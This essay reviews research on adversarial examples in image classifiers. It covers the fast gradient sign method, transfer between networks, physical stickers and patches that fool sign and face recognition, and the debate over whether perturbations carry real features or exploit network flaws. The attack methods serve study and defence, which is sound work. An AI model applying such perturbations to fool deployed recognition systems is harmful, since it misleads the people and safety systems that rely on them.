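# Adversarial Examples: Errors or Responses to Real Information?

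## What adversarial examples are and why their status is disputed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model give an answer that people judge plainly wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) created the best-known one by adding an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A neural network labelled the original "panda" and the altered version "gibbon". Its confidence was 57.7% for the panda and 99.3% for the gibbon, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

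Researchers have known how to make adversarial examples since 2013, but they still disagree about what these inputs show. Some think the network has simply failed, and that the failure reveals its competence was always shallow. Others think it has responded to something real in the picture that people cannot see or do not use. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) still describes adversarial examples as "poorly understood at a mechanistic level".

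### Classifiers, labels, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of this research, the usual list has 1,000 labels. The program receives the picture as numbers that give the strength of each of three colours at each pixel, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture becomes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns these into one score per label, converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and returns the label with the highest percentage, which researchers call the model's confidence. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain explains in Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* that the usual conversion (softmax) has no option for declining to answer. Even a meaningless picture therefore gets a label.

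The classifier computes its output from the input using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, the programmer feeds in pictures with known labels and computes a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low percentage. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Training slightly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over the whole collection of pictures.

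Making an adversarial example only requires swapping which part of the training calculation is fixed and which part varies. Andrej Karpathy's post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* explains this with a banana. During training, one holds the picture fixed and calculates how each weight affects the banana score. To attack the classifier, one instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how each pixel affects another score, such as the one for cat. The same software can do both calculations.

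### The definition

Let x be the original picture, f(x) the label that the classifier gives it, and δ (delta) the perturbation, meaning the list of small changes to the pixel values. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example when

- f(x + δ) differs from f(x), which was correct;
- people give x + δ the same label as x;
- no single entry of δ is larger than a fixed limit ε (epsilon), written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

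Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who discovered adversarial examples, used a slightly different formulation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by overall distance, that would produce it. They succeeded with every sample they tried on every network they studied. One figure shows randomly chosen photographs that, once perturbed, were all classified as "ostrich".

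Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, point out that the standard definition covers inputs designed to cause a mistake. It does not require that the model disagree with people or that the change be invisible. If the task is to say whether a number is prime, the correct answer is the same whatever people say. Pictures are harder because an altered photograph no longer records a real scene, and it is not obvious what its true label would be. Elsayed and colleagues therefore assume that the label people gave the clean picture still holds. This is a sensible convention for a change that nobody can see, but it fixes the correct answer by stipulation.

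### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how so small a change can move the answer so far by using a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. The perturbation δ adds w·δ to that score. Raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε makes this increase as large as the limit allows, because every change then raises the score. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score grows by ε × m × n.

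If a picture has 150,528 values, each with a weight of size 0.01, then changing every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. A score that began at −5 ends at 5.5. The logistic function, a standard way to convert scores into probabilities, turns these into 0.7% and 99.6%. If coin tosses decide the sign of each change instead, the changes mostly cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of values, so it is 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03, and the probability stays at 0.7%.

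The attack works because the photograph has so many pixels. Karpathy's post includes a toy classifier with only ten inputs, which limits the attacker much more.

| | Ten inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change to each input | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Shift in score, signs matched to the weights | 5 | 10.5 |
| Typical shift in score, random signs | 1.6 | 0.03 |

A neural network is not a linear classifier, but over short distances it behaves much like one, with the gradient standing in for the weights. This gives the recipe that Goodfellow and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method: δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the pixels. The recipe takes one step and needs no search. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it raised the error rate of one network to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in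 the wrong answers. (The limit there was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a visible change, though people read the digits without difficulty.)

The panda example uses the same method with ε = 0.007. On the scale the network used, this matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change is lost when the image is converted to 8 bits for publication, so the two printed pandas are identical.

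Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it is "not rational" for a classifier to respond to a perturbation if every entry is finer than the precision of the input. This is persuasive for one pixel value but less so for 150,528 of them, because a tendency too weak to notice in any single measurement can still be good evidence when it runs through a great many. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the weights are a good guide to what is in the image. If training set them to match something about gibbons, a step along them adds a faint trace of gibbon, but if training left them partly arbitrary, the same step adds only a pattern peculiar to the network.

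### Invisible changes, nonsense images, stickers and plain photographs

Perturbations like the panda's have received the most study, and a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 models trained this way, the newest from 2024. The most resistant ImageNet model labels 62.12% of pictures correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 78.80%, compared with 91% for the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the highest accuracy under changes of up to 8/255 is 75.28%.

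In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps those that a network scores highest. The network labelled many of the results as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Some looked like television static and others like abstract wallpaper, and people would not have guessed the labels. But the patterned images often shared features with the objects named. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the algorithm needed to produce only the features that distinguish a class from other classes, which did not require drawing a whole starfish.

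Other attacks use visible physical objects. Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, laid a printed sticker on a table, which made a classifier label the photographed scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. According to Communications of the ACM, a University of Michigan team made a network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign by putting coloured stickers on it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, describes patterned spectacles that led a face-recognition network to identify a female researcher as a male colleague 88% of the time. People notice these objects but consider them irrelevant.

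Finally, some unaltered photographs cause the same sort of failure. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them into a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures in 200 familiar classes, discarded every picture that a widely used network (ResNet-50) got right, and then picked out clear, unambiguous ones by hand. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 80. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the selection, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at roughly 90%.

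Many of these mistakes are easy to understand. Networks labelled hummingbird feeders "hummingbird" and associated snow with shovels, as one might expect of systems that learned from whole photographs, backgrounds included. Other mistakes are less easy to understand. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the label switched between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Nobody had added anything to the photographs in either case, so the networks were responding to something already in them.

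Natural failures of this kind have also proved much easier to reduce. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model of the same name, trained on billions of captioned pictures, that scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A. But the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a much older network misclassified them, and a search aimed at the newer model might well find others that it misclassifies.

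### The first explanations

Szegedy and colleagues found their discovery hard to reconcile with the networks' good performance on ordinary test pictures. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" in the space of possible images, too rare to turn up in a test set but close to every picture in it, much as there is a rational number close to every real one. Others blamed overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental details of its training pictures along with what those pictures have in common. An adversarial perturbation would then trigger the model's response to these memorised details.

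Random noise, however, does not have this effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Perturbations many times smaller, but computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. The statistician Cosma Shalizi concluded at the time that the effect was explained by the structure of the change rather than its size. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* also contains an early objection to calling these errors failures. Shalizi speculated that perhaps "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do", since ten million training pictures leave enormous gaps in the space of possible images, and training rewards a network only for doing well on pictures like those it was given.

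Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, but small changes to many pixels can then add up to a large change in the output. The proposal accounted for several results. Simple linear classifiers were vulnerable too, which would be unexpected if the complexity of deep networks were the cause. Training on random noise barely helped, as the coin-toss calculation suggests, while training on adversarial examples cut one network's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. The RBF network, a strongly non-linear model, made many mistakes, but its average confidence in them was only 1.2%.

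They also wrote that networks that do well on test pictures have not learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared these networks to "a Potemkin village", a facade that holds up on ordinary pictures but is exposed by unusual ones. This claim goes further than the linear explanation, which describes how a small change moves a score but does not establish what the score was tracking.

### Why transfer made the noise reading hard to hold

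Adversarial examples computed for one network can also fool others, which would be unexpected if they exploited only the accidents of one network's training. Researchers call this tendency transfer. In an early experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and computed perturbations of test digits to fool the first network. When they enlarged these perturbations somewhat, the second network mislabelled 43% of the perturbed digits. Random noise of the same size produced 2.7% errors, barely above the rate for untouched digits. Without the enlargement, the effect was far weaker, with error rates of 5.9% for the perturbed digits and 2.4% for noise.

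Different networks also tend to agree on the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network and a simple linear classifier gave the same label to 84.6% of the adversarial digits that both got wrong. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the two would agree about 11% of the time. An ensemble of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, still misclassified 91.1% of the examples computed against it, even though averaging should have largely cancelled out the quirks of individual networks.

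Unrelated systems can also give the nonsense images the same label. The journalist David Berreby spoke to Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, for Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015). George had pointed an unrelated phone app at a printout of the wavy "starfish", and the app also labelled it "starfish". Jeff Clune, one of the image's creators, told Berreby that networks "all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", and that they agree on many things no person would call a school bus.

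Adversarial examples do not always transfer between networks. Nguyen and colleagues found images that fooled one network but not another, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that most small perturbations transfer only between models of the same family. But enough transfer occurs that, as Buckner observes, overfitted noise is hard to defend as an explanation, so something common to many networks must be responsible.

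That still leaves two possible explanations for transfer. The networks learn from similar data, since even the two halves of MNIST are samples of the same handwriting, and they are also built in the same way. A flaw common to all networks would transfer just as well as real information about gibbons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), for instance, traces transfer to the way networks pack more features into their internal space than it has dimensions.

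### Four questions

Whether the "gibbon" answer is an error or a response to real information is several questions, and their answers may differ.

1. Does the perturbation carry information? Random noise carries none about the label. Andrew Ilyas of MIT suggests in Communications of the ACM that ordinary pictures contain patterns that give away the class but are very faint, and experiments with deliberately mislabelled training pictures test whether perturbations contain them.
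2. Whose information is it? Photographs of gibbons may really share some faint regularity, in which case the perturbation adds a little of the world to the panda. Or it may add only a record of the network's own weights, or a by-product of the way networks process pictures.
3. Can people make sense of the response? With the red stitching of the "baseball" they can, once they know the label. With the panda's perturbation they cannot, even when someone magnifies it. An inability to see a pattern is a fact about people, though, and does not show that the pattern is absent.
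4. Is the answer wrong? This depends on what the classifier was supposed to report. If the task is to name the animal in the photograph, "gibbon" is wrong even if the perturbation carries perfectly good information about gibbons. If the task is to report which class the pixel values most resemble, by some measure that people do not share, the verdict is much less obvious.

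## Evidence that perturbations carry information about the label

If a new network can learn a class from perturbations alone, the perturbations carry information about that class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by training a network only on perturbed pictures. The pictures labelled "dog" mostly showed other things, and only the perturbation pointed towards "dog". The network learned to recognise ordinary photographs of dogs, so the perturbations must have contained information about dogs. The researchers concluded that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to see.

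### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a single number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or the strength of a pattern for which nobody has a word. They consider two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. A feature is ρ-useful if

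E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

Here E means the average over labelled pictures (x, y) from the data, and ρ (rho) is a number above zero. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means that the feature usually points to the correct class. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the attacker may apply to x, "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach with them, and γ (gamma) is again a threshold. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It indicates the correct class on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong one.

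A feature can be both highly predictive and fragile. In an invented example, two measurements vary independently within each class, and the attacker may change them by a total distance of up to 0.2.

| | Measurement A | Measurement B |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the two classes | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change of 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.89 |

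B is the better predictor, but the class averages on it are only 0.2 apart, so a change of 0.2 reverses it. The best possible classifier for these data weights A and B by their class averages divided by their variances, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It labels 98.7% of ordinary cases correctly, but only 9% of attacked ones. A classifier that ignores B labels 84.1% of ordinary cases correctly and 78.8% of attacked ones.

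More data would not protect the classifier that uses both measurements, because it is already ideal for unaltered cases. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of problem more generally, using two bell-shaped classes. They prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's limit is the same in every direction, while the data vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ordinary training does not account for this mismatch, because only a feature's usefulness affects the loss.

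### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, an image dataset whose ten classes include cats, dogs, deer and frogs.

1. An ordinary network (a ResNet-50) trains on the 50,000 correctly labelled training pictures and learns to label the photograph "cat".
2. A random draw gives the photograph a new class, in this case "dog".
3. The attack follows the gradient for 100 small steps to lower the network's loss for "dog". The total change (the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all 3,072 values) may not exceed 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 0.009 per value, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.
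4. The network now labels the photograph "dog", although people still see the same cat. The photograph enters a new training set with the label "dog".
5. Once every picture has gone through the same steps, a new network with random starting weights trains on the new set alone.
6. The new network labels ordinary, unaltered test pictures, and the experimenters score its answers against the correct labels.

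About 5,000 pictures end up with the label "dog". Because the labels are drawn at random from all ten classes, roughly 500 of these pictures show cats, 500 show ships, 500 show actual dogs, and so on. A picture's visible content is therefore unrelated to its label, and only the perturbation connects the picture to the label.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a version with fixed targets, in which each picture gets the label of the next class on the list. In CIFAR-10, "deer" follows "cat" and "dog" follows "deer", so our cat is labelled "deer", and every picture labelled "dog" shows a deer. They repeated both versions on restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

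| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet scores are harder to compare with guessing, because the "dog" class combines 118 of the 203 original categories. If the test pictures keep those proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58%. But the mislabelled training sets would not train a network to do this, because random targets make every label equally common and fixed targets label every dog picture as some other animal.

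*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 result, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the scores were 55% and 44%.

### Why random and fixed targets give different results

With fixed targets, the visible content of a picture perfectly predicts its incorrect label. The new network can therefore learn that things shaped like cats are called "deer", which lowers its score on ordinary pictures. It can also learn from the perturbations that a certain faint pattern means "deer", which partly offsets the loss.

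Ilyas and colleagues checked how often the fixed-target network gave the label that the visible shapes would suggest, which was the next one on the list. It did so for 16.2% of test pictures and gave the correct label for 43.7%. As a control, they built the same training set with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on fragile patterns. A network trained on this version gave the next label for 65.5% of test pictures and the correct label for 5.8%. The pattern that an ordinary network responds to can therefore outweigh a perfectly reliable visible cue during training.

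Random targets also make the task easier for a reason unrelated to non-robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply to comments on the paper in the online journal Distill, describes a single robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. Each attack moves the feature towards the assigned label, so the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.1, and a network can learn from this small correlation that +1 means "cat". If the labels are swapped instead, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack only brings it to −0.9, so the network can still learn that +1 means "dog".

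Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this effect could contribute. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and trained a simple model on those features alone. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-target pictures and 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-target ones. The 23.5% is a lower limit, since a more complex model might extract more. Robust features therefore account for part of the 63.3% random-target score, so the fixed-target score, though lower, is the better evidence.

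### Removing the non-robust features

If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training pictures should produce a more robust network even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues could not delete such patterns directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training picture x, say of a dog, they picked another picture at random, say of a ship. They then adjusted the ship picture's pixels to make ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ as small as possible, where x′ is the adjusted picture and g is the list of numbers that the robust network computes just before it assigns its scores. They labelled the result "dog". It contains the dog features that the robust network uses, but everything else comes from the randomly chosen picture and so has no systematic connection with the label.

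A standard network was then trained on these pictures in the usual way. The table compares it with three other networks on CIFAR-10, at two limits on the total size of the perturbation.

| Training pictures and method | Unaltered | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Originals, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
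| Filtered through an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robust filter lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points and raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. The ordinary filter gave no such protection, so the improvement did not come from the filtering procedure itself. The network's design and training method were also unchanged, so the data must be partly responsible for the vulnerability.

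The filter is far from perfect, however. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and allowed each pixel value to change by 8/255, the network trained on filtered pictures scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They then used the network trained on filtered pictures as a filter. The new pictures mostly resembled the unrelated starting pictures, as they do with an ordinary network, which suggests that the network was again using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues explain that a robust feature may contain many non-robust ones, so pictures that preserve the robust feature also preserve the non-robust ones.

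### How shared features would explain transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, two networks that learn from similar data will tend to find the same ones. If both have learned the faint "dog" pattern, a perturbation that adds it will make both give the same wrong answer. This would explain why networks make the same specific errors.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures they had made with a ResNet-50, and recorded how well each then did on ordinary test pictures. They also trained each design normally and recorded how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The designs that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often. The relationship held when they counted only cases in which the fooled network gave the intended wrong label.

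The pattern rests on only five network designs, and a design that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures whatever the pattern's source. Transfer could also arise because networks arrange overlapping features in similar ways, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and teach a new network almost nothing. Engstrom and colleagues accept this result. They claim that standard attacks exploit useful features, so repairing other flaws would not make networks safe from attack, but they say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from such features.

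### Whether the labels leak the first network's knowledge

Each label in the new training set is the first network's answer for that picture, and the first network learned from correct labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the second network simply recovers some of what the first one learned. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation, and normally do it by training one network on another's answers. Wallace argues that wrong answers can also reveal how a network works, with or without a perturbation.

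His main experiment used no perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it labelled 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He then had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on this set alone scored 49.7% on the ordinary test pictures, higher than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with fixed targets.

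In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits and then had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels read 91.04% of real digits correctly. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures raised this to 94.5%.

Wallace also used 32 random points on a plane, each with a random label. He trained one network until it memorised all 32 labels, then perturbed each point until the network changed its answer. He trained a second network on the perturbed points with their wrong labels, and this second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would match at least that many about one time in a hundred.

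Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. They conclude that the second network must be learning features, as they hypothesized. If the perturbations contained only patterns that were useless for ordinary pictures, the second network would learn those and do badly on the test. They interpret Wallace's CIFAR-10 result in the same way. Because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, a half-trained network may label a horse in a green field "frog". A new network trained on many such errors learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs. They also point out that training a second network on many of the first one's answers does not always work, since Nakkiran's perturbed pictures have such labels too and teach almost nothing.

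I think both sides are describing the same process, and that they disagree mainly about what it proves.

 

Imitation alone cannot explain the second network's accuracy on new photographs, because a perfect imitation of a useless network would also be useless. In the example with 32 random points, the data contained no information about the world, and the perturbations passed on an accidental pattern that the first network had memorised. The CIFAR-10 test photographs were new to both networks, so whatever the second network learned must hold for photographs in general. The first network learned this information from photographs, and the perturbations carried it to the second.

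In Wallace's digit experiment, however, the new network learned to recognise the visible shapes of digits from pictures of clothes. Success on a test therefore doesn't prove that a network is using a faint, invisible pattern, even if such patterns were all it had to learn from. The fixed-target experiment is less affected by this problem, because there the visible shapes lead to the wrong label.

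### Later experiments and a mathematical account

Medical images show the same effect. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound scans, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. Networks trained only on the mislabelled images scored 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. Mouton and colleagues attribute these scores to non-robust features alone. That claim is too strong, because Goh's leakage can also occur with random targets.

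*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 remained noticeably accurate after further training on adversarial examples with their wrong labels, even when all the new examples were mislabelled. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network already predicted the wrong labels. Its loss on them was therefore low, and the extra training had little to correct.

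These experiments do not explain how information about a class gets into a perturbation. In the simplest linear classifier, each training step adds a small multiple of a training picture to the weights if the picture belongs to class +1, and subtracts that multiple if it belongs to class −1. The finished weights are a blend of all the training pictures. An attack that changes a picture in the direction of the weights adds a faint copy of this blend to it.

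Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that something similar happens in sufficiently wide networks with two layers, whatever the data. In the simplest case, the perturbation of picture xₙ points in the direction of

Σₖ yₖ · Φ(xₙ, xₖ) · xₖ,

plus a limited remainder. The sum runs over all training pictures xₖ with labels yₖ, and Φ is a positive number that depends on the pair of pictures. A single perturbation can therefore hold traces of the whole training set. Kumano and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a second network trained on such perturbations gives the same answers as the first. They leave open whether the first network's answers are correct. The theorem thus supports Wallace's description of the process, and the evidence that the copied knowledge is about real objects still comes from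 test scores.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gives an earlier proof that accounts for the advantage of random targets. It splits the second network's decision into a part due to the mislabelled pictures and a part due to the perturbations. When labels are random, the contributions of the pictures mostly cancel, while those of the perturbations add up. For a typical test picture, the advantage of the perturbations grows with the square root of the number of training pictures. The proof assumes a simple network and training pictures that have almost nothing in common, which is not exactly true of real photographs. It also covers perturbations added to pure random noise. The noise contains no objects that could reveal the label, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture, yet the second network can still learn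 to classify natural pictures.

### From predicting a label to being right

These results strongly suggest that perturbations are more than noise, but they do not show that "dog" is the right label for the perturbed cat image.

Suppose a faint pattern appears in 90% of dog photographs and 1% of others, and one photograph in ten shows a dog. Among 1,000 ordinary photographs, 90 dogs and 9 other things have the pattern, so a photograph with the pattern shows a dog 91% of the time. If an attacker then adds the pattern to 1,000 photographs of cats, none of those photographs shows a dog, but the pattern still predicts dogs in ordinary photographs. The perturbed cats don't change its usefulness, because E in the definition of usefulness is an average over the original data, which don't include them.

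The definition also takes the correct label y from people. When Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful, they mean that it agrees with the labels people gave. By the same labels, the perturbed photograph is a cat. Their experiment cannot overrule that label, because it relied on human labels to show that the pattern was informative. The photograph shows a cat, though it contains a pattern typical of dog photographs.

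A useful pattern can mislead a classifier even when nobody has tampered with the image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied blur, noise, contrast changes and compression to medical scans. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the classes.

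| | Tissue slides, original | Tissue slides, degraded | Retinal scans, original | Retinal scans, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial training | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The ordinary networks did better on images like their training images and much worse on degraded ones. Mouton and colleagues blame the second result on the networks' reliance on non-robust features, but they did not train any network to cope with the degradation, which might have narrowed the gap. If they are right, these features carry real information about tissue and disease, but only in images made under conditions similar to those of the training images.

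Visible features can also mislead a network, such as when it treats snow as evidence of a shovel. But reversing a visible feature usually requires a change that people would notice and that might lead them to label the image differently too, whereas an attacker can reverse a non-robust feature without changing the human label.

The two invented measurements show how a wrong answer can be a reasonable response to the evidence. A typical member of class +1 has A at 1 and B at 0.1. If an attacker moves B to −0.1, the best possible classifier chooses class −1 with 99.8% confidence. That confidence would be exactly right for an unaltered case with the same measurements, because B is the more reliable guide and clearly indicates −1. The classifier uses the information correctly but gets this case wrong because its calculation assumes that nobody has changed the measurements.

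## Evidence that perturbations exploit the network's own flaws

A perturbation can make a network classify an image as a plane without adding any feature that photographs of planes share. Nakkiran showed this in his Distill reply to Ilyas and colleagues by constructing perturbations that exploit the flaws of one network. Other researchers have proposed that ordinary attacks also exploit flaws in the network. Some think the flaw is the shape of the boundary between classes, and others think it is the way a network packs many features into few dimensions.

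### Perturbations that fool only one network

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a dog "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient towards "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, and other networks may respond to the blue as well. Nakkiran wanted to remove this shared part. He trained a network f on CIFAR-10, along with ten more networks of the same design but with different random starting weights. He then changed the picture x in small steps to lower

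L(f, x, plane) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, dog),

where L is the loss and f₁ to f₁₀ are the ten other networks. The sum is low when f answers "plane" and the others still answer "dog". He then tried the result on a new network that had played no part in the construction.

He also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, giving every picture the label of the next class on the list. The table gives his results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

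| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Produces the same wrong label in a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled pictures: correct label on real photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled pictures: next label on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels, much as it would have if the images had not been perturbed. A perturbation can therefore make a network predict a class without carrying usable information about that class.

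Ordinary perturbations may still contain such information. Nakkiran had to design his attack to avoid what networks share, and he concludes that standard attacks find features while "bugs are abundant as well". His own perturbations may also contain some information, because the second part of the sum rewards changes that raise the other networks' confidence in "dog". Those changes may strengthen faint dog patterns, which would also push a new network towards the visible shapes.

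Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, conceded that adversarial examples do not come from the data alone. A network need not learn every useful non-robust feature in its data, and some features might be learnable only by certain network designs. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that failed to fool a new network were also not useful for training one.

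In Nakkiran's other example, each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from slight pixel noise. The pictures contain no faint pattern, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test picture. To memorise a white picture labelled "black" among nearly identical ones labelled "white", the network has to change its answer over very short distances. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the errors.

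He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that gives the same values on all ordinary pictures but different values on slightly altered ones. This function is useful and fragile, so it counts as a non-robust feature, but its fragility comes from its construction, not from the pictures.

### Non-robust features under other ways of training

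If non-robust features really belong to photographs, we might expect them to be useful to networks trained in other ways too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using pictures filtered through an ordinary network so that only the network's features, mostly non-robust, remained connected to the labels. They made a second set using a robust network as the filter.

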